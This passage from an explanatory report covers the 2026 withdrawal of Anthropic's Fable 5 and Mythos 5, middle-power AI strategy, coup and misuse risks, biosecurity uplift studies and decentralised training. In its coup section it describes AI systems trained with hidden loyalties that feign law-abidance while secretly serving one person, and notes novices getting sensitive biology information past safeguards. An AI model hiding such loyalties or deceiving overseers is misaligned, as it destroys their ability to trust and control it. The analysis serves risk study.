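Foreign customers fared worse than American ones even when access was being restored. Some American organisations regained access to Mythos 5 on 26 June, but on 30 June Anthropic was still working with the government on access for its international partners. An expert quoted in Cyber Daily's *Anthropic suspends access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) expected the ban to "reverberate" across the Asia-Pacific region.

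Oxford Martin School's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* describes a choice between dependency and weakness for countries that cannot train frontier models. If they adopt American or Chinese systems, the supplying country can restrict the service or steal data. If they do without, their economies and armed forces fall behind those that use AI.

In February 2026, four months before the ban, *The Race Worth Winning* (Leicht and Ball, 2026) advised such countries to compete at using frontier AI in their governments and economies, where they could hope to lead, rather than at building it. Using a model is much cheaper than training one, but it makes a country more dependent on access. A government that has rebuilt its tax office or hospitals around a model has more to lose when the model is withdrawn.

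### Carnegie's four scenarios

Winter-Levy and his colleagues argue that the right strategy for these "middle powers" depends mainly on how fast the frontier moves and on the size of the frontier gap, which they call the frontier premium. They combine fast or slow progress with a large or small gap to describe four possible worlds: Adopt for Advantage, Transform or Die, Tiered Access and Chokepoint World.

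Chokepoint World is the scenario with fast progress and a large gap between the leading developers and the rest. One company or a small group builds advanced systems that others cannot easily copy. Large amounts of compute keep producing big improvements, labs learn to block distillation and protect their methods, and the United States keeps its lead in chips, partly through export controls. The US government then has the motive and the means to restrict the best systems. Allies may lobby for special access for their government agencies, but the public gets little or no access.

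The June 2026 withdrawal showed that the means to cut a country off from frontier models already exist. The damage was limited because a country that lost Fable 5 could turn to open-weight models about four months behind the frontier. When open-weight models are this close, a cut-off does little harm at any speed of progress, and a country's position depends more on how well it uses AI. Fast progress makes it harder to use AI well, because companies and public agencies have less time to adapt to each new generation of models. When the gap is large and progress is slow, a cut-off is harmful, but a country has years to bargain or build something of its own.

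Winter-Levy and his colleagues acknowledge that the two variables are not independent. A lag of the same number of months is a larger gap in capability when progress is faster, so a rapid rise in capability could bring Chokepoint World closer even if the followers were no more months behind than before.

AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* argues that great powers can keep AI restricted if its main value is military, but that if its main value is economic, they gain from a lead only by spreading the technology through their own economy, and ideally to allies. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 show how hard it can be to separate military from economic uses. They were one model, and concern about cyberattacks led to the withdrawal of a product that people used for ordinary work.

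### Leverage over the supply chain

A country that controls something the AI industry cannot do without could threaten to withhold it. The Netherlands has ASML, which makes lithography machines, and Taiwan has the chip maker TSMC. Winter-Levy and his colleagues think such leverage is valuable in almost every future, and most valuable in the futures most dangerous for middle powers. They point out that Taiwan would be worse off today if it had not invested in semiconductors in the early 1980s.

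That example also shows how long such a position takes to build. Most countries have no comparable position, and to build one they would need to guess now which part of the supply chain will be scarce in ten years. Leicht argues in *The Awareness Gap* that middle powers underestimate the scope and speed of AI progress and are mishandling their positions as a result.

The leverage that some countries do have would take effect slowly. Anthropic switched off Fable 5 the day the directive arrived. If the Netherlands stopped exporting lithography machines, the AI chips already in data centres and the machines already in chip factories would keep running. The shortage would affect American labs only as planned factories fell behind schedule. At double the recent pace of progress, the country without access would fall further behind during that time.

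Carrying out the threat would also harm the country making it. ASML would lose sales, and the Netherlands would face the retaliation while other European countries shared the benefit. The United States could retaliate by imposing tariffs, ending intelligence sharing or blocking exports of Nvidia's chips. This kind of leverage is therefore more useful for deterring a cut-off than for reversing one, and it deters only if the US government believes the other government would accept the losses.

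Some governments prefer to make themselves useful to the stronger country. Chatham House notes that aligning with a superpower gives a country quick access to the best technology without the cost of developing it, but leaves it vulnerable if relations worsen. Forethought, a research organisation, suggests that countries host secure data centres for frontier labs in return for guaranteed access, and use so much AI that cutting them off would be very expensive for the labs.

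Both ideas work better against a company than against a government. Anthropic did not want to lose its foreign customers in June, and a contract guaranteeing their access would not have let it ignore the directive. A data centre inside a country protects it more than a contract does, because the host government could keep the chips. Without the model weights, though, it would have to run other models on them.

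### A jointly built frontier model

Anton Leicht, a fellow at Carnegie, thinks middle powers should also build their own frontier models. He expects frontier AI to become a core input to every economy, and the countries that own it to keep pulling ahead of their customers. Reed reports Leicht's estimate that the project would cost a group of allied democracies about $500 billion over four years. In the same interview, Leicht compares it to a warplane, which a government buys to have rather than to make a profit.

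At $125 billion a year, the project would have about an eighth of what the world now spends on AI chips and data centres. That is still about three times Anthropic's rate of spending in the third quarter of 2026, when it spent roughly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure. But Anthropic's spending on compute has been growing fourfold a year. If that continued, it would overtake the coalition's annual budget in about ten months, probably before the coalition had finished its first large data centre.

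The coalition would then be a follower on a fixed budget, as in the MIT model. It could still eventually reach any fixed level of ability, which might be enough for tasks where performance has a ceiling. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) sets a lower goal of this kind. It accepts that no middle power can match American or Chinese capabilities alone, but argues that together they can preserve meaningful technological agency. A model good enough to keep hospitals and tax offices running during a cut-off would meet that goal and cost much less than one meant to lead the world. Open-weight models may already be sufficient for countries with enough chips to run them.

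The project would also need American chips. Leicht expects the United States to try to stop it, and says its members would have to threaten to restrict supplies such as ASML's machines to get through the early years. Members would therefore still face the risks of using supply-chain leverage, and would face them at the start, before they had their own model to fall back on.

Leicht wants the project to run like a frontier company, with as much autonomy as possible, because committees of governments are slow. That would help it keep up, but each member would have less say over the model it had paid for. Control would still spread from one government to several, which no rental agreement offers. But a small member could be outvoted on who may use the model, and countries outside the group would have one more foreign supplier to choose from that could also switch them off.

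## Seizure of power by a few and misuse by many

The US government withdrew Fable 5 because it feared misuse, and critics objected that officials were taking too much power over AI. In the extreme versions of these worries, AI could help so many people build weapons of mass destruction that someone eventually uses one, or a small group could use AI to seize control of a state. Spreading AI capability widely makes a coup harder but misuse easier.

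### How AI could replace the people a ruler needs

Even a dictator needs soldiers who will fire when ordered and officials who will carry out decisions. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners detained Mikhail Gorbachev and sent tanks into Moscow. The special forces they had counted on to storm the Russian parliament refused, and the coup collapsed within three days.

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a Forethought report, that AI could remove this protection. If machines could do the work of soldiers, police and civil servants, a ruler would no longer need those people's consent. Strikes would also lose much of their force, because the economy could run without the strikers. The report describes three routes to a coup:

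- **AI loyal to a leader.** A head of state replaces staff with AI systems that obey him personally, and pushes for military systems that put his orders above the law.
- **Hidden loyalties.** The head of an AI company has systems trained to appear law-abiding while secretly serving him. If AI does most of the company's research, each generation could build the same loyalty into the next without any employee noticing, until an army buys one.
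- **Exclusive access.** A few executives or officials keep for themselves a system that is far better than anyone else's at strategy, persuasion, hacking and weapons design.

The plotters would not need to control a whole army. Davidson and colleagues point out that past coups have succeeded with a few battalions, provided the rest of the armed forces stayed out of it.

To prevent this, the report recommends that developers train AI systems to refuse to help with a coup, whoever asks. Independent groups would examine the models, training data and code for hidden loyalties. Security rules would bind senior executives as well as junior staff, and several independent institutions would have access to the best systems. Governments would buy military AI from more than one supplier and ensure that no single person could command enough of it to stage a coup. The report also advises against merging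 AI development into one national project unless other dangers make that necessary.

Giving several institutions access to the best model still leaves its developer in control. The rules on military AI do spread control, because a second supplier or commander can refuse to take part.

A leader who was already gaining power could dismantle many of these safeguards. Davidson and colleagues accept this, but argue that no one person can remove all of them, and that a leader who never sees a clear opportunity may never try. They also think agreement on safeguards is easier now than it will be later, because nobody yet knows who would be in a position to seize power, so even powerful people have reason to want protection from everyone else.

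Audits for hidden loyalties would be hard to carry out. Anthropic could limit what METR saw and published, but these audits would require access to more sensitive material, including training data and code, even if the company's chief executive objected.

### When a capability gap matters for a coup

Exclusive access is dangerous only if one group is far ahead. The models publicly available in 2026 do not show such a lead, but a lab could have one in its unreleased models. A small lead could also grow quickly if one lab sped up its research and its rivals did not.

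A ruler could use loyal AI to replace soldiers who might have refused his orders, even if the systems he bought were no better than his opponents'. This depends on how much military work AI has taken over and whether the AI would refuse an illegal order. Strong competition between labs would do little to prevent it, except by giving the government a choice of suppliers.

Hidden loyalties are an intermediate case. A rival lab with similar skills might detect them, but an inspector with much weaker tools might not.

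Courts, legislatures and the press are the other protection. Because they work slowly, a rapid rise in capability puts pressure on them even where they are strong. The withdrawal of Fable 5, for example, lasted less time than most court cases. A country where officials already ignore court rulings would have much less protection.

### The vulnerable world hypothesis

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and people cannot put a drawn ball back.

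In his main example, Bostrom asks what would have happened if a nuclear bomb had needed only a battery, some metal and two sheets of glass. Real bombs need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to make. A government could try to ban nuclear physics, but it could not explain why without giving the secret away, and scientists elsewhere would rediscover it. It also could not remove all the world's glass and metal. Sooner or later someone would destroy a city, and others would follow. On this view, humanity avoided that outcome through luck.

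The hypothesis is that if technological development continues, it will at some point produce capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation leaves what Bostrom calls the semi-anarchic default condition. That condition has three features:

1. States cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from committing even the acts that almost everyone opposes.
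2. The world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems where vital national interests are at stake.
3. People's motives vary widely, and a few people would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

Bostrom defines devastation as an event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. He treats the hypothesis as an open question, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

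A simple calculation shows why the number of people with a dangerous capability matters so much. Let N be that number, q the share of them who would use it to kill on a huge scale, and s the chance that such a person succeeds in a given year. If attackers act independently, the chance of at least one successful attack in a year is about

1 − e^(−Nqs)

Suppose, purely for illustration, that one person in ten million would try and that each attempt has a 10% chance of success:

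| People with the capability | Expected attackers | Chance of a successful attack each year |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.001 | 0.01% |
| 1 million | 0.1 | 1% |
| 100 million | 10 | 63% |

To bring the bottom row back to 1%, police would have to stop 99% of the attackers, or defences would have to cut the success rate from 10% to 0.1%. The risk of a coup does not add up in the same way, because rivals with similar capabilities can block each other. Millions of well-meaning people with the same AI cannot stop one person from releasing a pathogen unless they also have a defence against it.

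Bostrom's urn metaphor can make disaster look more certain than it is, because people who keep drawing from an urn that contains a black ball must eventually draw it. But some inventions are defences, and the order in which inventions arrive affects how dangerous each one is. Bostrom allows for this by saying that a period of vulnerability ends once preventing unacceptable damage becomes reasonably affordable.

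He argues that to be able to deal with any invention of this kind, civilisation would need constant surveillance of everyone in the world, in some cases before the invention appeared. A ruler planning a coup would find such a system extremely useful. His narrower remedies are less dangerous. For example, a few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, so that nobody else needed to own a DNA synthesis machine. Scientists would have wide access to DNA without controlling the machines, just as customers can use a closed AI model without controlling it.

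### Evidence from a biology laboratory

Much of the concern about AI and mass killing centres on biology. METR (2026) notes that in early 2025, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. But someone who can get a correct answer may still fail at the lab work.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of AI assistance with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. The researchers assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants had 39 four-hour sessions in an equipped laboratory in Massachusetts. They worked alone on tasks that together model the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The staff who judged the results did not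 know which group each participant was in.

The main measure was whether someone completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus of a type common in gene therapy. Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) did so, a difference that chance could easily explain.

This result is weak evidence that AI does not help, because so few people succeeded that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Hong and colleagues had designed it around expected success rates of 40% with AI and 19% without. Far more people succeeded at growing cells, 69% with AI and 55% without. Pooling all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI also had a higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 procedural steps the researchers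 tracked.

The low success rates are still somewhat reassuring. About 94% of participants failed, even though they were given a working laboratory and all the materials. A real attacker would have to obtain both without attracting attention, but could take longer than eight weeks or work with others.

AI helped much more when the whole task was on a computer. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 novices difficult biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, and they beat experts on three of the four tests where a comparison was possible. The AI models often did better alone than with a novice, so many participants were not getting the best out of them. About 90% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite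 the models' safeguards.

One explanation for the difference between the two studies is tacit knowledge, the practical skill people acquire by doing something or watching it done. In the laboratory trial, both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource. But Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the participants' conversations with the models and found that the models often gave wrong advice. Models from 2026 gave more accurate advice. If bad advice was a large part of the problem, newer models have already reduced it. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, also warn against relying on people's inexperience for security, because the simplest forms of biological misuse need only basic laboratory skills.

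The trial provides little evidence about the models of December 2026, because participants mostly used Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5, o3 and other models of that generation. GPT-5 arrived only in the last two weeks or so. The models ran without safety classifiers, so the trial tested what they could do rather than what an ordinary customer could get from them.

A repeat of the wet lab study with newer models could show a larger effect. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters said that if a future version of the study found that AI made success five times as likely, they would associate that result with twice the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. In their forecasts, the risk of an outbreak rises less than the chance of success in the lab, presumably because an attacker also needs materials and a motive.

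Novices may also be the wrong people to study. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* explains that AI agents can increasingly run specialised biological design software on their own. This lets more people use such software and lets experts test many more designs. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, describes five cases, disclosed by Anthropic in September, in which scientists used Claude for worrying biology research. Anthropic blocked the work, but Gounder stresses that this was voluntary and that no law would have prevented the research. If the scientists had used an open-weight model on their own machines, no company would have seen the research.

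### Whether defence can keep up with attack

Widespread access to powerful AI is catastrophic only where attack outpaces defence. Defenders have to stop every attack because an attacker needs to succeed only once, but they can sometimes share one solution with everyone.

Software is the best case for defenders. A company that uses AI to find a flaw in its program can fix it and send the update to all its users at almost no cost. Anthropic's Project Glasswing relied on this when it gave defenders the first Mythos model about two months before Fable 5 went on sale. Hospitals and factories with old equipment benefit less, because they may be unable to install an update quickly or at all.

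Biological attacks are harder to defend against than software attacks. A pathogen can copy itself, while people have to manufacture and deliver each mask and dose of vaccine. The first Covid-19 vaccines took about eleven months to go from a published genetic sequence to approval, which was unusually fast. AI might shorten the design stage, but trials, manufacturing and delivery would still take time. A rapid rise in capability could therefore favour attackers in biology even if it favoured defenders in software.

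The frontier gap determines how long defenders have to prepare. If they get a new capability four months before it appears in an open-weight model, they have four months to protect themselves against people who misuse that model. The gap is longer in cyber security, but while that leaves ample time to update a web browser, it is too short to replace a hospital's equipment.

A longer gap helps defenders, but it also gives whoever holds the model more time with a capability that nobody else has, which the coup report calls exclusive access. Sharing early access among many independent institutions reduces this conflict. Glasswing partly did this by including foreign governments, but Anthropic chose the partners and the US government could cut off the foreign partners.

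### How 272 experts rated the two dangers

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports how AI experts from 37 countries rated 24 risks over the five years to 2030. The study ran three rounds between September and November 2025 using the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's ratings and reasons, and can then change their answers.

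Each expert divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to something like democracy. The experts did this once assuming that companies and governments would carry on as they were, and once assuming that they would take pragmatic, cost-effective precautions.

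| | Weapons and cyberattacks | Power centralisation |
|---|---|---|
| Average severity, from 1 to 5 | 3.49 | 3.47 |
| Chance of catastrophe without new precautions | 21% | 18% |
| Chance of catastrophe with precautions | 12% | 11% |
| Experts who put it among their top three concerns | 26.8% | 23.5% |

Power centralisation ranked fourth of the 24 risks for severity, just behind dangerous capabilities, competitive dynamics, and weapons and cyberattacks, which all scored 3.49. It ranked second as a top concern, behind weapons and cyberattacks. The differences are too small to rank one danger above the other, since the 95% intervals for catastrophe without precautions overlap, at 15% to 27% for weapons and cyberattacks and 12% to 25% for power centralisation.

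Each category covered more than one scenario. The power centralisation category included an unfair distribution of benefits, so an expert could rate it highly out of concern about inequality without expecting a coup. The weapons category covered armies as well as lone attackers.

The probabilities deserve some caution. People who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than other experts, and respondents rated severity only for risks in their own areas of expertise. Saeri and colleagues note that specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do. The survey is also a year old, and the experts finished it before the first Mythos model and the export ban.

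The experts rated companies that supply computing and data among the least vulnerable to AI risks, and users and the public among the most vulnerable. They agreed that users were extremely vulnerable to the centralisation of power. This supports the platform view's claim that the owners of infrastructure bear little of the risk that their infrastructure creates for others.

### A few systems under wide control, or many systems with strong defences

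Some writers on AI safety propose keeping the number of very powerful systems small and widening political control over them. They argue that if AI lets ordinary people design cheap weapons that no defence can stop, somebody has to limit who has the most capable AI. Whoever does this needs enough power to find and stop unapproved training, so these writers consider some concentration unavoidable and focus on who sets the goals of the remaining systems. A legislature could vote on the goals, or the AI could consult digital representatives of individual voters. Supporters think the danger of a coup is greatest while a project is still building its system, so they would give legislators the right to inspect the project from the start.

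This design would give citizens some control over what the systems did, even if they could never run one themselves.

Centralised control also creates a position that someone planning a coup would want to capture. The legislature's votes would count only if the AI obeyed them, and a system with a hidden loyalty could follow the legislature's instructions for years before it stopped. Whoever ran the enforcement agency would have exceptional powers of surveillance. Some defenders of concentration reply that this risk is tolerable, because AI could make goods so cheap that even a mildly generous ruler would keep everyone well off. But people who already have great wealth and power often do little for distant strangers, and the public would have no way to remove a ruler who turned out to be cruel.

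Enforcement would also have to expand every year. At the growth rates in the MIT model, better chips and algorithms cut the cost of training a model of a given ability almost fourfold a year. A model that costs $1 billion to train today would cost about $1.3 million in five years. An agency that could watch a few dozen large data centres would then have to watch thousands of small ones. Restriction may delay the spread of a capability long enough to prepare for it, but preventing it permanently would take something close to the surveillance Bostrom describes.

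People who prefer to distribute AI would use that delay to strengthen defences by improving software security, detecting outbreaks earlier and checking who orders dangerous materials. They would also spread capability fairly evenly, so that companies and countries could protect themselves and no one group could dominate the others. They think the world can coordinate much better than it does now without a world government or a monopoly on AI. They concede that their approach works poorly when some groups are far ahead of the rest.

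Supporters of restriction object that defenders would have to counter every weapon that AI could cheaply design, because an attacker could use any one they had missed. Checks on materials have a similar weakness. If preventing an attack meant watching every laboratory in the world, restricting the AI might be less intrusive. Releasing a model's weights also can't be undone if the defences turn out to be inadequate.

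Defences take time to install, and until they are ready, a few organisations would hold the most dangerous capabilities under either proposal. Even a society that intended to distribute everything would therefore need the safeguards against coups. It would also have to decide who judges when the defences are good enough, because the organisations holding the capabilities would have an interest in saying they are not.

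## Training models over the internet

Only a few organisations hold the most dangerous AI capabilities, partly because so few own enough chips to train a frontier model. If universities, companies and volunteers could combine their small stocks of chips over the internet, they might train a strong model without renting a hyperscaler's data centre. Several groups have trained models of up to 72 billion parameters this way, but the largest run used about a thousandth of the compute of a frontier training run.

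### Why ordinary training needs fast links

Training adjusts a model's weights over many thousands of steps. The simplest way to split the work among groups of chips is to give each group its own copy of the model. At each step, each group processes different text and calculates how the weights should change. The groups then average their results and apply the same change, so the copies stay identical. No group can start the next step until the average is ready.

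These changes take up about as much space as the model itself, so every step requires sending billions of numbers. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) explains that chips in the same server exchange hundreds of gigabytes a second, and separate servers in a data centre exchange tens of gigabytes. Internet connections typically carry hundreds of megabits a second, about a thousand times less than the links between servers. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that training a model like DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters, would take 5,000 years over home connections.

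Because every group of chips waits for all the others, one broken chip can stop the whole run. When Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on 16,384 H100s, it had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. A data centre has spare machines and can restart from a saved copy of the model. But volunteers' computers join and leave every few minutes, so a run that restarted each time would make little progress.

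### How low-communication training works

In 2023 researchers at Google DeepMind published DiLoCo (short for Distributed Low-Communication), a method that lets sites work alone for long periods. Most later methods are variations on the same cycle:

1. Every site starts with the same weights, θ.
2. Each site trains its own copy on its own share of the data for H steps. Site m ends up with weights θₘ.
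3. Each site calculates its overall change, Δₘ = θ − θₘ, compresses it and sends it to the others.
4. The sites average the changes from all M sites: Δ = (Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δ_M) / M.
5. Every site updates the shared weights to θ − αΔ, where α sets the size of the update, and the cycle starts again.

If α is 1 and there is no compression, the new weights are the average of the sites' weights. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) notes that the original method produced much better models by adding momentum, which carries part of the previous rounds' changes into the next update.

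Compression can make the messages much smaller. In *Covenant-72B*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) divided most of their model's weights into blocks of 4,096 and sent only the 64 largest changes from each block. Each change took 2 bits for its value and 12 for its position, so a block took 896 bits. Sending all 4,096 changes as 32-bit numbers would have taken 131,072 bits, about 146 times as many. Each site recorded what it left out and added most of it to its next set of changes, so small changes in a consistent direction were eventually sent.

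Between exchanges, the sites' copies of the model drift apart. The DiLoCo paper found that this caused only a small loss of quality when sites trained for up to 500 steps between exchanges. But the loss grows with the number of sites. Epoch AI reports that going from one site to eight is equivalent to losing a third of the training compute. If each further eightfold increase had the same proportional effect, 10,000 sites would need about six times as much compute as a single data centre to train an equally good model.

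### A bandwidth example

A site that sends the changes to a 72-billion-parameter model as 16-bit numbers must send 72 billion × 16, or about 1.15 trillion, bits. Over a connection of 1 gigabit per second, this takes 1,152 seconds, or about 19 minutes. The table assumes that each training step takes 40 seconds, as in the Covenant-72B run, and that the chips sit idle while the site sends its changes.

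| How the site sends its changes | Sending time per exchange | Sending time per step | Share of time spent training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every step, uncompressed | 19 minutes | 19 minutes | 3% |
| Every 30 steps, uncompressed | 19 minutes | 38 seconds | 51% |
| Every 500 steps, uncompressed | 19 minutes | 2.3 seconds | 95% |
| Every 30 steps, compressed as in Covenant-72B | 16 seconds | 0.5 seconds | 99% |

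With good compression, sites can exchange changes often enough to limit drift and still spend nearly all their time training. The table leaves out the time it takes to receive the other sites' changes, which can be longer than the time it takes to send them.

In Lidin and colleagues' training run, participants trained for 20 minutes at a time and then took 70 seconds to exchange their changes to the model, so the chips were training 94.5% of the time. The paper gives limits of 500 megabits per second for downloads and 110 for uploads. Each participant had to download changes from up to 19 others, which would take about ten minutes at 500 megabits per second, so the limits probably applied to each of a participant's eight chips separately. That would give each participant a total download speed of about 4 gigabits per second, which few homes have.

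### The largest runs so far

| Run | Developer | Parameters | Training data | Participants | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | Prime Intellect | 10 billion | 1 trillion tokens | Up to 14 approved sites with 112 H100s | 32.7% on MMLU |
| Consilience 40B (2025) | Nous Research | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion tokens | Approved participants | 24.2% on MMLU |
| Covenant-72B (2026) | Covenant AI | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion tokens | At least 70, about 17 at a time | 67.1% on MMLU |
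| Pluralis-8B (2026) | Pluralis Research | 8.6 billion | 500 billion tokens | 330 computers, mostly with consumer chips | Loss close to that of ordinary training |

MMLU is a set of multiple-choice exam questions on which guessing scores 25%, so Consilience 40B had learned almost nothing that this test measures. Covenant-72B did slightly better than Llama 2 70B (65.6%), which Meta trained in the ordinary way on almost twice as much text. Llama 2 did better on some other tests, including one of everyday common sense. The two models also learned from different data, and Covenant-72B's training ended with a selection of higher-quality text, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the training method.

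Llama 2 came out in 2023, so matching it is not impressive by the standards of 2026. *ImportAI 449* (2026), an issue of Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark's newsletter, describes Covenant-72B as a model people would have been pleased to use in 2023 or 2024. That puts it around two years behind the frontier at its release, while the best open-weight models were about four months behind.

Anyone with the right hardware could join the training run for Covenant-72B, but each participant needed at least eight of Nvidia's B200 chips to hold and train a full copy of the model. With 17 participants at a time, the run had computing power equivalent to a little over 300 H100s. Huawei's Horinger site has more than 200 times as much.

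Pluralis let owners with less hardware contribute by splitting its model into seven consecutive stages. Each contributor's computer held one stage, compressed its results about a hundredfold, and sent them to a computer holding the next stage. If a computer dropped out, the system sent its work to another computer holding the same stage. Over 40 days, computers joined 669 times and left 607 times. Avraham and colleagues report that the run processed 63% as much text per unit of compute as a conventional cluster of H100s.

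Splitting a model this way may work better as models grow. If each layer becomes twice as wide, the traffic between stages doubles but the computation quadruples, so the chips spend a smaller share of their time waiting.

The later stage of training, in which a model practises solving problems, is easier to spread across many computers. Each can produce attempted solutions using a slightly outdated copy of the model and send back only the text. Prime Intellect did this with more than 800 computers for INTELLECT-2, a reasoning model with 32 billion parameters. But Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) point out in *Distributed and Decentralised Training* that INTELLECT-2 seemed to do worse in outside tests than the model it started from. Prime Intellect trained the successor, INTELLECT-3, centrally.

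### BlockTrain

In the Pluralis run, computers holding different stages of the model had to communicate constantly, because each stage learns from an error signal that passes back through all the later ones. *Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain* (Toth and Oprisa, 2026) describes a method that avoids this by giving each block of layers its own training task. The method adds random noise to the correct answer, and each block learns to recover the answer from a different amount of noise. To produce text, the finished model starts from pure noise and passes it through the blocks in order.

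A computer can therefore train one block without waiting for the others. If several computers train the same block, a coordinator averages their updates.

So far Toth and Oprisa have shown this only on a very small scale. Their main model had twelve layers and, judging by the size of the layers, around 40 million parameters, well under a thousandth as many as Covenant-72B. They trained it on a single chip to predict Wikipedia text one byte at a time, and its loss was 1.359, compared with about 1.32 for a similar model that they trained in the ordinary way. With six workers on one machine, the loss was 1.385.

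The researchers also trained a model on three computers connected over the public internet. Loss fell from 5.58 to 1.81, so the method can learn across a real network, but 1.81 is still much worse than 1.32. In simulations of slow networks, the model did as well as with perfect connections when 86% of updates arrived on time, and got much worse when fewer than about 60% did. The paper's figure of 75.8 billion parameters refers to running a model across three computers, not training one.

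### How far behind the frontier such runs are

A common approximation of six operations per parameter for each training token gives about 4.8 × 10²³ operations for Covenant-72B. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* implies that Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶, or 1,000 times as many. At the speed Covenant's network had reached in December 2025, a run of that size would take almost 18 years.

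Epoch AI estimated in December 2025 that the compute used in decentralised training runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for frontier models. If both trends continued, decentralised training would catch up in about five and a half years, in 2031. Growth has since slowed. By the same approximation, Covenant-72B used only 1.6 times as much compute as Consilience 40B, and Pluralis-8B used much less than either.

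It is also unclear how many chips people would contribute. Epoch AI looked at two precedents:

- Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins, was the largest of its kind. At its peak speed, 100 days of training would provide 2 × 10²⁵ operations, about 40 times as many as Covenant-72B used but still far fewer than Grok 4.
- Bitcoin's network has about $30 billion of equipment. The same money spent on AI could pay for a run of 3 × 10²⁷ operations, several times larger than Grok 4.

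People built the Bitcoin network because it paid them, so a decentralised project would probably need to pay its contributors to reach that scale. Covenant AI has already paid contributors with a cryptocurrency. But someone has to value the model enough to fund those payments, and a network less efficient than a data centre has to pay more for the same result.

### How the same methods help large companies

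Large companies can use low-communication training to connect their own data centres. Google DeepMind trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four regions of the United States over links of only 2 to 5 gigabits per second. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports that this was more than 20 times as fast as conventional methods over the same distance. In a simulation with eight data centres, the new method needed 0.84 gigabits per second, compared with 198 for ordinary training. Models trained both ways had almost the same average test score, 64.1% and 64.4%.

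Google's version uses a central computer to collect updates from whichever sites are ready, so a broken or slow site does not hold up the others. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* simulated 2.4 million chips, each failing about once a year. An ordinary run that could continue on the remaining chips after a failure spent only 40% of its time on useful work. Splitting the chips into 16 groups raised this to 86%. Google can also combine old and new chips in one run, which makes the chips it already has more useful.

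Companies with enough money can instead buy faster links. Epoch AI describes a hypothetical 10-gigawatt run spread across 23 sites near existing American power plants. Connecting them with 4,800 kilometres of optical fibre would cost about $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centres. The sites could then share their changes after every step, and the run would take at most 5% longer than at a single site. The analyst Dylan Patel says in Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* that Microsoft has signed deals worth more than $10 billion to connect its data centres.

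Kryś and colleagues use "distributed" only for one organisation training across several sites, and "decentralised" only for a community training without a central coordinator. For the leading companies, the main benefit of distributed training is access to electricity. A company that cannot get 10 gigawatts in one place may be able to get 500 megawatts in each of twenty places. Kryś and colleagues therefore expect these methods to reinforce the leading companies' dominance. Any technique that community projects invent is also available to the hyperscalers, which have far more chips to use it on.

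Low-communication training lets community projects that could never build a large data centre train useful models below the frontier. It also removes one limit on hyperscalers' growth. Overall, the technique supports the platform view more than the utility view, at least at the frontier.

### Who supplies the chips and who makes the decisions

Many people can supply the chips for a model without having any say over it. In the Covenant-72B run, Covenant AI chose the model's design and training data. Software called a validator scored each participant's updates by testing whether they improved the model, and checked that participants had trained on their assigned data. On average, 24 participants submitted updates in each round and the validator accepted 17. Spare participants kept the run going when someone left, so no participant could influence the project by threatening to leave.

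The participants did get access to the finished model, but so did everyone else, because Covenant AI published the weights under an open licence.

Covenant AI's training run depended on Bittensor, a cryptocurrency network that rewards people for contributing compute, and Covenant AI did not control the network's rules. In April 2026 it left the network and accused Bittensor's co-founder, Jacob Steeves, of "punitive actions" and of keeping authority over a supposedly decentralised system, according to The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026). Steeves denied suspending payments to Covenant's projects but did not respond to the claim that he effectively controls the three-person group that approves upgrades, according to The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit*.

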